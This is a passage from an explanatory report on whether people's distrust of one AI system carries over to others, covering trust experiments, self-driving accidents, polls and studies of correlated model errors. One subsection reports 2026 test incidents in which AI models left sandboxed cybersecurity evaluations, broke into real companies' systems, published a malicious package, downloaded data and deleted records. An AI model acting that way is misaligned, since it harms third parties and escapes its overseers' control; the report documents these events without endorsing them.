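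The strange answers reduced trust in Dewey by 75 percent more than the understandable ones, and reduced its expected accuracy on other parenting questions by 80 percent more. Parents then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of articles. Dewey's link was the choice of 49 percent of parents who had seen understandable mix-ups, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones.

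In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman also found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognize. Raising participants' expertise weakened the effect, perhaps because someone who can check an answer has less need to guess the algorithm's reliability from one silly error. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people underestimate object detectors that fail on images humans find easy.

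Dreyfuss and Raux regard the parents' reaction as a mistake because Dewey's answers are mostly very useful. This is probably true, but testing it would require comparing many chatbots to see whether those that make strange mistakes also make more mistakes overall. If so, the parents were partly right. There is a better reason to think their reaction was the reverse of what it should have been. Any parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice and ask again, whereas an answer that is nearly on the subject is easier to mistake for a good one.

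### From a human expert to the AI assisting them

When a human expert makes a mistake, people seem to blame the expert, not the AI. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students choosing courses with an academic advisor. For some of them, the advisor overlooked an invalid choice. An AI assistant then caught the error, either because the advisor had asked it to check or because it monitored the session automatically. In a version without AI, the advisor found the error by checking a rule book. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

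Participants who saw an error trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use the advisor again, even though the schedule was correct in the end. Their trust in the AI assistant did not change significantly. The effects on ratings of the advisor and AI as a team were weaker and less consistent.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with higher stakes. They had 166 people imagine they were patients and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. In the combined data from both tests, the expert's errors lowered all eight ratings of the expert but again affected trust in the AI much less. The effect of errors did not differ reliably between the advisor and the technician. In the medical version, participants also thought the technician was more expert when the AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician asked it for help or worked without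 it.

These results look different from those of the airline experiments, where a pilot's error made passengers trust the plane's devices less. But those devices had not corrected the pilot, whereas the AI assistant had just caught a mistake. Some participants may have trusted the assistant less because of its association with the expert, and others may have trusted it more because it was right. If the two effects were about equal, the average would stay the same. Neither study can show whether distrust spreads from the expert, because neither had a group in which an AI was present but the expert found the error without it.

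The AI may also have had little trust left to gain. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that trust was high on the first trial and could only be lost, although the researchers had expected participants to distrust the assistant until it proved accurate. Similarly, before Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw any results, 43 percent of their predictions gave ChatGPT a 100 percent chance of solving the problem. People who start out this confident will notice an AI's failures more than its successes.

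The evidence for the advising result is also limited, because only 109 participants had an AI assistant to rate. That gave the researchers about a 73 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small loss of trust. In both studies the AI was always right when it stepped in. Nobody has yet used this design to test how an AI's mistake affects trust in the expert.

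### Why spread within one system is easier to justify

A person who sees an assistant do badly at maths has some reason to doubt its trivia answers too, because the same training produced both and the same method may produce both confidence scores. To extend her doubt to another company's assistant, she has to suppose a shared cause that she can't see. Without other information, s should therefore be higher between two tasks for one system than between two systems doing one task.

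It should still be less than 1, and the partial carry-over in the betting game and the three-task experiment fits this. The same amount of carry-over would be much harder to justify if the second task had gone to a system with a different maker and different training.

A product that looks like one system may also have several parts. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that a product can pass different questions to smaller specialized models, in which case it can be a mistake to carry distrust from one kind of question to another. In Dewey, for example, the matching software is separate from the advice, which people wrote and checked. An irrelevant answer is evidence that the matching software is poor, which is a reason to expect irrelevant answers on other topics, but it is not evidence against the advice. A parent who then doubts what Dewey tells her about safe foods in pregnancy has blamed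 the wrong part. But she would need to know how Dewey works to see this, and most users know very little about how AI products work.

### Whether people act on their distrust

Reported trust and behavior don't change in fixed proportion. In the smart-home experiment by Lopez and colleagues, people's trust in reliable rooms and their use of them could change separately. In the betting game, people kept risking less money after their judgments had recovered, so measuring only their judgments would have missed the lasting effect.

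The Dewey experiment went furthest in recording real behavior. For three weeks, Dreyfuss and Raux checked whether participants' internet addresses appeared in the chatbot's records. Of the parents who had seen understandable mix-ups, 3.3 percent asked Dewey at least one question, compared with 1.3 percent of those who had seen strange ones (p = .045). The second rate is less than half the first, but the difference is between about 15 people and 6. The count would also have missed any parents who later used the chatbot from a phone on another network.

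A stated preference can be a poor predictor of use. In the first group, 49 percent of parents chose the link to the chatbot over the articles, as did 39 percent in the second, but only about one in 15 of those who chose it in the first group went on to ask it anything. Most parents in both groups who didn't use Dewey probably had no question to ask that month.

People seem most likely to act on distrust when they have an easy alternative. The parents in Dewey's study could have a long list of free articles instead, so even a modest loss of trust could change their choice. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' study had to do the work themselves if they didn't give it to the AI, and their confidence in doing it affected their decision as well as their opinion of the AI. The advising and medical studies measured only whether people intended to use the expert again, and a student with one assigned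 advisor may have no choice.

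## Public incidents, market data and surveys

When a self-driving car kills somebody or an AI model breaks into a company's computers, millions of people hear about it, while other makers' products work as before. Such incidents could show whether distrust spreads outside experiments, but pollsters have mostly asked about "AI" or "self-driving vehicles" without naming a maker.

### Two accidents with self-driving cars

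On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In an American Automobile Association (AAA) survey of about a thousand US adults in late 2017, 63 percent of drivers had said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicles Slips* (2018) reports that the figure was 73 percent when AAA asked again in early April. It was 71 percent in the following year's survey.

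Chance would rarely move the figure by more than about 4 points in samples of this size, so fear almost certainly rose. It is less clear how much of the rise was due to Uber. Five days after Herzberg died, a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on crashed in California, killing the driver, and many of AAA's April respondents had probably heard about both crashes. The figure had also fallen from 78 to 63 percent during 2017, so it could change considerably without an accident.

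The question didn't name a company, so someone who would now refuse a ride with Uber but accept one with Waymo, Google's sister company, had to give a single answer for both.

Toyota and Nvidia stopped their own road tests after the Uber crash. Toyota said the accident might upset its test drivers. Nvidia used the same computing hardware in its test cars that it supplied to Uber, and it did not yet know whether that hardware had caused the crash. Its reason was more like that of the nuclear operators in the opening section.

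The second accident happened on 2 October 2023, when a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide.

Waymo, Cruise's main rival in the city, kept its permits and grew. Regulators let it expand to Los Angeles in March 2024, and between May and August its paid rides doubled to more than 100,000 a week.

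Waymo could have grown like this even if Cruise's accident had damaged trust in it. For example, if companies A and B each have 100 regular riders and A shuts down after an accident, thirty of A's riders might switch to B while ten of B's own riders give up on robotaxis because they think they're dangerous. B would then have 120 riders, a fifth more than before, even though it lost a tenth of its original riders because of the accident. Waymo was also adding cars and opening its service to more people, which would have increased its rides regardless of what people thought of Cruise.

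Over a longer period, opinion of AI drivers has improved. Gallup found that the share of Americans who say AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026, mostly because more of them now think it drives about as well. Opinion could have dropped and recovered between the two surveys, but the results show no sign that Cruise's accident did lasting damage to other makers.

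### When a scandal hurts a rival and when it helps

Marketing researchers have studied the same problem with ordinary brands. Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?*, found that a scandal is more likely to spread when the brand at fault is typical of its category and when the competitor resembles it on the feature involved. A competitor that people see as different on that feature can escape the damage and may gain from the comparison.

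This may explain why Waymo did so well. Most people see Cruise and Waymo cars as the same kind of thing, so a fault in driverless technology should have hurt both companies. But California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which concerned only Cruise's conduct, so people who blamed its managers had no reason to think less of Waymo's.

Roehm and Tybout also found that a competitor's denial helped when the scandal had already spread to that competitor, but backfired when it had not, presumably because the denial raised a suspicion people hadn't had. In the week after Herzberg's death, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident that its technology could have handled the situation. AAA's survey suggests he was right to speak up, since many people had become more afraid of self-driving cars in general.

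When a rival's chatbot fails, an AI company may not know whether its own customers connect the failure to its product. It could ask a small sample of them how much they trust the product before deciding whether to issue a statement to everyone.

The brand research may underestimate how far an AI failure spreads, because participants in Longoni and colleagues' study expected fewer errors from a second brand than from a second algorithm.

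### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI models had entered other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Disclosed | Whose model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Several models left an isolated test and hacked another company |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Models entered the systems of three organizations |
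| 4 August | Anthropic, in a UK government test | A model took unauthorized actions on the live internet |
| 5 August | Meta | A model hacked another company |
| September | Google | Gemini hacked three companies |
| September | Anthropic | A fourth incident came to light, dating from January |

The harm varied. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then entered a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties but stopped after identifying them as real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its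 task.

The Indian Express reported Google's incidents in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the British case differed from its other four because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Journalists reported the incidents as a series, so readers of a single story could learn about several companies. The CNN story published by ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026), began, "Add Meta to the list of companies with AI agents going rogue." CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described it as the third such case in recent weeks, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) connected it to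 the incidents at "rivals Anthropic and OpenAI".

That makes the summer of 2026 different from the Uber crash. Several AI companies had reported failures of their own, so a person who trusted AI companies less by the end of August may not have spread her distrust from one to the others. Distrust would have spread, in the sense used in the earlier sections, if she had lost trust in a company that had reported no failures.

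She would have had some reason for that too, because if several leading companies have had such an incident, another may have had one that it hasn't found or disclosed. The incidents could also share a cause. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Anthropic traced its models' internet access to a partner's misconfigured tests, and that Meta also blamed its evaluation partner.

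The news gives a biased sample of companies. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other AI labs to review their own tests. A lab that does so and finds no problems has little reason to announce it, and few newspapers will print the story if it does.

The incidents are also weaker evidence about everyday assistants than about models in security tests. Anthropic had given its models hacking exercises without the safeguards in its released products, and it considers the same behavior unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound within limits, because ordinary users rarely ask an assistant to break into a server.

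### Did opinion change afterwards?

A Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closest to showing a change. As Lange (2026) reports in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 39 percent of 1,277 US adults said in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. The September figure was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March.

A 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. The September poll has a margin of error of 3 points, and if the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points. The pollsters would need about 4,000 people in each poll to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise this small.

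The August figure is also too late to serve as a baseline, because OpenAI and Anthropic had made their first disclosures in July. If opinion dropped sharply in the last week of July, the August figure already includes that drop.

Americans were turning against AI before the incidents. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll from March in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, or about a point a month. If opinion on the Reuters/Ipsos question was moving at a similar speed, about a third of the rise between August and September would have happened without the incidents.

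A survey published after an AI incident can make an earlier trend look like a reaction to it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that more than half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 37 percent in 2021. News outlets reported this in August, between the Meta and Google disclosures, but Pew had interviewed its 3,488 respondents from 22 to 28 June, weeks before the first disclosure.

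In May, more than 70 percent of respondents told Economist/YouGov that AI was developing too fast, according to Сизов's *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (2026), a Ukrainian roundup of American polls. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of 2,140 US adults said the same in late September to AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. A difference in how the two organizations recruit respondents or worded the question could account for a gap of about 6 points, and is a more likely explanation than the incidents having made people more relaxed about AI.

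The incidents involved hacking, which worries many Americans. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 percent who saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Without a June result for the same question, the poll can't show whether the incidents raised the hacking figure.

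If the worry did grow over the summer, people probably got it from the news and not from their own experience. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls from June and September and finds no detectable increase in the share of adults who had experienced a cyber incident. In this respect the public was much like the people who read about Tammy Dobbs's home care and then judged a system they had never used.

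The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two survey waves that asked the same core questions. The second ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so a third wave would allow a before-and-after comparison. In the first wave, in February and March, 17 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next decade and 42 percent expected a negative one.

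Researchers at Rutgers and Northeastern universities were already conducting a survey when the news broke. It ran from 5 July to 1 August, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, so the researchers could compare people who answered before 21 July with people who answered later. They would have to allow for differences between quick and slow responders, especially as the survey did not use a random sample.

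### Use has risen anyway

More people were using AI even as opinion of it worsened. prorevnews' *Polls* (2026), a repost of a Futurism article, cites Pew figures showing that 49 percent of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and a quarter use them daily. In the same poll, 40 percent expected AI to affect society negatively and 16 percent positively.

Much of this is consistent, because someone can find a chatbot useful for writing emails and still think AI will be bad for the country, either because it may take jobs or because other people will misuse it. Americans judge AI more favorably when asked about its effect on themselves. In the October poll, 57 percent said AI was bad for society, and 49 percent said it was bad for them personally.

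The gap may exist partly because people judge the AI they use by its record and other AI systems by news coverage. That would fit the opening section's argument that a system's own record should soon outweigh another system's failure. But "good for me personally" also covers AI's effects on a person's job and electricity bill, so the question is a poor measure of trust in a particular assistant.

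Trust in AI-generated information is a narrower measure, and it has been stable. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 21 percent of Americans thought they could trust such information most or almost all of the time, hardly changed from April 2025, while 51 percent used AI for research. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, so a survey that asked only about harm might have wrongly suggested that trust was collapsing.

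People who use AI without much trusting it may check its answers, or use it where a mistake would do little harm. AP-NORC's results fit the second possibility, as only 12 percent of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote, and 10 percent to find out how to register. But people don't always avoid AI when a mistake could do harm. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many people ask AI about health and household budgets, even though Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders.

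Total use also doesn't show movement between products. If a million people left one company's chatbot for another's after an incident, the share of adults who use chatbots would stay the same. The Quinnipiac and Pew figures also date from before the disclosures, so they show that people will use AI despite general misgivings, but not how people responded to the incidents.

### Telling one company from another

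In September, YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asked whether AI companies could control their models and prevent hackers from using them to access confidential data. The question is close to the subject of the incidents, but respondents could not indicate that they trusted one company, such as OpenAI, and distrusted another, such as Meta.

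A survey by CNBC and Generation Lab asked about specific AI executives. More than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70 percent distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). All three companies had reported an incident by early August, but there is no earlier figure to show whether distrust had risen. The article links the distrust to anger about data centres, fear for jobs and a $17 billion settlement by Meta. People may also distrust a chief executive and still think that his company's chatbot gives good answers.

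Several other news stories in September could each have produced a 3-point rise. A researcher publicly quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. The leading AI companies also called for slower development, and according to Lange, 69 percent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had been following those calls.

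An experiment could separate the effect of these incidents from that of other news by keeping some people from hearing about the incidents, but that is impossible when they are widely reported. Comparing people who heard about them with people who didn't is a poor substitute, because those who follow AI news probably had different opinions to begin with.

Pollsters could instead compare opinions of different companies, including some outside AI. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. As a hypothetical example, suppose a survey like this ran before and after an incident at one AI company, and trust fell by 12 points for that company, 7 for an AI company with no incident, and 1 for banks. If the fall for banks reflects a general loss of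 trust in business, the incident lowered trust in the first AI company by 11 points and in the second by 6, so a little over half of the distrust spread to the second company.

Such a survey would have been possible with the largest AI companies for nine days in July 2026, when OpenAI had disclosed its incident and Anthropic had not yet disclosed its own. If trust in Anthropic had fallen by more than the general trend in that time, this would have been a fairly clear sign that distrust had spread. That distrust would also have been hard to call mistaken, because Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had done much the same.

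## Whether AI systems fail alike

Whether people would have been right to lose trust in Anthropic after OpenAI's disclosure depends on how alike the two companies' models are. Likewise, how much the woman with the parking fine should doubt assistant B depends on s, the chance that B shares A's condition. Researchers have compared the errors of hundreds of AI models. This helps, but they usually test whether two models get the same question wrong, while she wants to know whether B, like A, is bad at deadlines.

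### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the researchers took only the questions that both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. They then counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

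Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. If two models both miss it and pick among the three wrong cities at random, they will choose the same city a third of the time. When two of the tested models missed the same question, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than that.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
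|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The rate of agreement expected by chance is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm.

Random choice is a low baseline, though. People who get Australia's capital wrong tend to say Sydney, so two strangers who both missed the question would also agree more than a third of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically depending on the baseline, models and questions chosen. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers as equal, even though some are closer to the truth. A better baseline would be how often two people who miss the same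 question choose the same wrong answer.

If nearly every AI assistant would give the same tempting wrong answer to a question, assistant A's mistake is weak evidence that A is worse than the others. It also gives a user little reason to change her opinion of assistant B. She should expect B to make the same mistake on that question and still do well on most others.

### What makes two models err alike

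Kim and colleagues estimated how much more often two models agree on a wrong answer when they have something in common. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the other listed factors held constant.

| What the two models have in common | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 | +5.0 |

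Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, even when they come from rival companies. On Helm, two accurate models from rival companies would give the same wrong answer to about 74 percent of the questions they both miss, compared with 62 percent for two average models from the same company. Replacing a good model with an equally good one from another developer is therefore a poor way to avoid its mistakes.

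One reason may be that strong models miss few easy questions. They fail mostly where a wrong option is very tempting, while weak models fail for many different reasons. Mistakes in the answer key could add to this. If the key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, two models that both answer Canberra will count as sharing an error, and this will happen more often with better models. Rechecking the key for questions that strong models miss together would show how much of the pattern these mistakes explain.

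A third set of data has a similar problem. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the pairs. Models from different companies departed from the researchers' ratings in much the same way, with a correlation of about 0.65 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). But if the researchers rated an applicant too generously, every model that rated the applicant correctly would appear too harsh.

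The models in the study, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 in the résumé experiment, are also old by now. Since accurate models made more similar errors, today's models may be more alike than these were, but that is an extrapolation.

More recent work suggests the same but is not conclusive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues and a similar study by Goel and colleagues, and warns that counting the providers behind a group of models may overstate the group's diversity.

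*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures whether models are wrong on the same questions, which is closer to what a user needs to know. AI agents made forecasts for 50 questions. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.68 when they ran on the same model and 0.40 when they ran on models from different families.

A single agent in the experiment was wrong about 30 percent of the time. If two agents on different models both have that error rate, a correlation of 0.40 means that the second is wrong on about 58 percent of the questions the first gets wrong. For two agents on the same model, the figure is about 78 percent. Asking several agents therefore adds little. Ten on the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten with the cross-model correlation would be worth about 2.2.

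Some of this correlation comes from the questions. An election upset makes nearly every forecaster wrong, human or AI, so it isn't evidence that they share a fault. The 58 percent figure is useful for judging whether a second model will avoid the first one's error on a particular question, but it doesn't reliably predict how often the second model will be wrong next week.

### Faults that pass from one model to another

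Many developers start from a model that somebody else built. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, or use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. The component-sharing hypothesis holds that models with common parts will produce similar outputs. The clearest case in Kim and colleagues' data is a pair of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also process images. The image version builds on a related text model, and the pair gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions they both missed.

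Distillation can carry faults from one company's model to another's. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that defects an attacker could exploit in a large model may pass unnoticed to every model distilled from it. DeepSeek has distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and others have trained open models from five developers on answers attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who gives up on Claude could therefore switch to another company's model that was trained partly to copy Claude.

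However, models probably don't inherit anywhere near all of each other's faults. A common architecture raised agreement by less than 8 points on Hugging Face, which would take an average pair from about 40 percent to 47 percent, far below the 97 percent for the two Llamas. Models with the same architecture can still differ in size and later training, and that training may remove some faults and add others. If two assistants descend from the same model, that is a reason to suspect a shared fault, and the reason is stronger when they are more closely related.

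### Similar errors and similar error rates

Two assistants can share mistakes even if one is wrong much more often than the other. They can also be wrong equally often but on different questions. The invented figures below show both cases for 100 questions about deadlines.

| | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | B's error rate overall | B's error rate where A is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors, different rates | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 33% |
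| Same rate, unrelated errors | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, A also makes every mistake that B makes, but B is wrong only a third as often. In the second, the assistants are equally accurate, but A's mistake on a question doesn't help predict whether B will get it right. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research in which real models were also equally accurate but made conflicting predictions about the same person.

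The overlap matters most to someone who uses B to check A. In the first row, B would repeat a third of A's mistakes and so appear to confirm them. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model to grade other models' answers. The grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it graded wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

The woman with the card payment, by contrast, is going to ask B a new question, so she needs to know B's error rate on deadlines. A's failure is useful to her only if assistants tend to share a weakness on deadlines. Current systems' error rates differ too much for her to assume this.

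AI systems differ in how often they guess when they can't answer a question correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to measure this. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model can't answer correctly where it guesses instead of declining to answer.

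In November 2026, that rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis had measured 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate of the four even though Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for factual accuracy on the same benchmark, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

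Suppose two models can each answer the same 60 questions out of 100. If the first guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, it will give about 24 wrong answers. If the second guesses wrongly on 4 percent, it will give about two. Evidence that models lack the same knowledge therefore doesn't show that they will mislead people equally often.

### One election, seven chatbots

An election test was similar to the woman's problem because it included registration deadlines. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe how the US nonprofit put voters' common questions to seven AI platforms before the November midterms. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) covered the results for the broadcaster NPR.

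In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude made such errors in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each platform gave about the same number of answers, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent.

The nonprofit concluded that errors depended more on the platform than on the question. A mistake by one chatbot was therefore mainly a reason to distrust that chatbot. It would have been a reason to distrust all of them if errors had depended mainly on the question.

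As a rough calculation, suppose a voter knows the seven error rates but not which platform has which. She picks a platform at random, and it gets a question wrong. That platform is now more likely to be one of the two bad ones, so its expected error rate rises from 14 percent to about 21. Each of the other platforms is now slightly less likely to be a bad one, so its expected error rate falls to about 13 percent. She should therefore trust the others a little more than before, which is a reasonable contrast effect.

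Most people don't know those rates. Someone who has hardly used a chatbot may be unsure whether chatbots in general can handle election rules. For her, one chatbot's error is evidence about the whole group, so she has good reason to trust the others less. How much distrust should spread therefore depends on what a person knows about AI systems as well as on how alike the systems are. Her distrust should become more specific after she reads a comparison like this one.

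The exact rates are open to dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through a programming interface. The nonprofit replied that its own comparison with the public website gave similar results. Three of the seven platforms belong to Google (Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode), so the test compared fewer than seven independent systems.

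Chatbots with different error rates can also get bad information from the same source. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides. The chatbots often went wrong because they cited websites with incorrect information, and those sites appeared to be partly AI-generated. If two assistants read the same faulty page, they may give the same wrong deadline even if their models have nothing in common. Other shared causes can also lie outside the models. For example, Anthropic and Meta both blamed evaluation partners for their 2026 hacking incidents.

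This kind of fault spreads widely but may not last. Once the website corrects the date, both assistants may give the right answer, but a model that is generally bad at dates will keep getting other dates wrong.

### One model under several names

Users can't judge how alike two assistants are without knowing which models they run on, and they often can't tell this from the product name. In November 2026, the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies that build on Chinese "open-weight" models. Anyone can download, adapt and run such a model, because its developer publishes the numbers that training produced. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) explain that a company can also rename the model and put it in other products without disclosing where it came from. They found that Chinese models are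 already widely used in the United States, and that much of this use is hard to track.

Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to the House committees' finding summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the popular programming tool Cursor, reportedly built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the House China Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*.

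A guest who gets a wrong answer from Airbnb's assistant may later use another company's assistant that also runs on Qwen. She would see two brands and have no obvious reason to connect them. The committees are concerned about national security, but users would have the same difficulty if both companies had built on an American model.

Even models from different countries may not be independent. The committees say that federal investigators found major Chinese developers harvesting the outputs of leading American models to copy their abilities. If so, a Chinese model may also have picked up some of those models' mistakes, although the investigation did not measure inherited errors.

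Kim and colleagues' data include an even closer match between two companies' products. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra both missed about 22 percent of the questions on Helm, or roughly 3,100. They chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of these, differing on only about four. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. A customer who switched from one to the other after a mistake would have gained almost nothing.

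*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen recommend an "AI bill of materials" and a standard for where companies get their models. A list of components would help a careful buyer see that two products use the same model, but it wouldn't show which of the model's faults remained after each company's changes.

### When B has a good record

High error correlations don't change the opening section's conclusion that lasting distrust of B is a mistake once someone has seen B do well on the kind of task A got wrong. Any fault B shared with A should have shown up in B's own record. The same reasoning applies to the perfect gauges that operators doubted.

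The same reasoning applies to chatbots, except that a company can replace the model behind a product and keep the name. B's record then partly describes the old model, so a user should give it less weight after a major change. A's failure may again be useful evidence about B if B's new model resembles A's. This follows from how the products work, but none of the experiments on trust has tested whether people take such changes into account.

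### When B is unknown

If a user sees one AI system fail and knows nothing about another, some distrust of the second is reasonable. Models make the same errors more often than chance can explain, and some share training data, parts or sources of information. But losing all trust in the second system would be excessive, because the chatbots in the election test differed too much for one's failure to show that the rest were unreliable.

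Nobody seems to have measured how much distrust should spread from one AI system to another. A published correlation, such as the 0.40 between different models' forecasting errors, would be the wrong value for s, because it describes errors on the same questions, while s describes whether B has the same general weakness as A. Two models' errors could have a correlation of 0.40 simply because some events are hard to predict.

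The leaderboards may already hold the data for a better estimate. Researchers could group the questions by subject and check whether models tend to do unusually badly on the same subjects, such as law. They could then measure how well one model's error predicts another's error rate on different questions in that subject. Kim and colleagues urge that leaderboards track correlations between models, which they say needs no new tests because models often answer the same questions.

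Nobody can yet say whether readers like those in Longoni and colleagues' study expect too many errors from a second algorithm. Learning that different contractors had built dissimilar algorithms reassured those readers. Knowing only that two language models came from different companies would be much less reassuring, since such models still share many errors.

### When A and B are the same model

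If brands A and B run on the same model, a user who loses trust in A should carry most of that distrust over to B. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes an analysis by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which institutions that use the same model make, in theory, perfectly correlated errors. The forecasting experiment found a weaker correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model, perhaps because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

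The two products may also differ outside the model. One company may give the model better instructions or connect it to a reliable database of legal deadlines. If A failed because its database was out of date, B may be fine. But if the model confused calendar days with working days, B probably will too unless its maker has corrected the problem. Distrust of A should therefore carry over to B more when the fault is in the model than when it is in what the company added.

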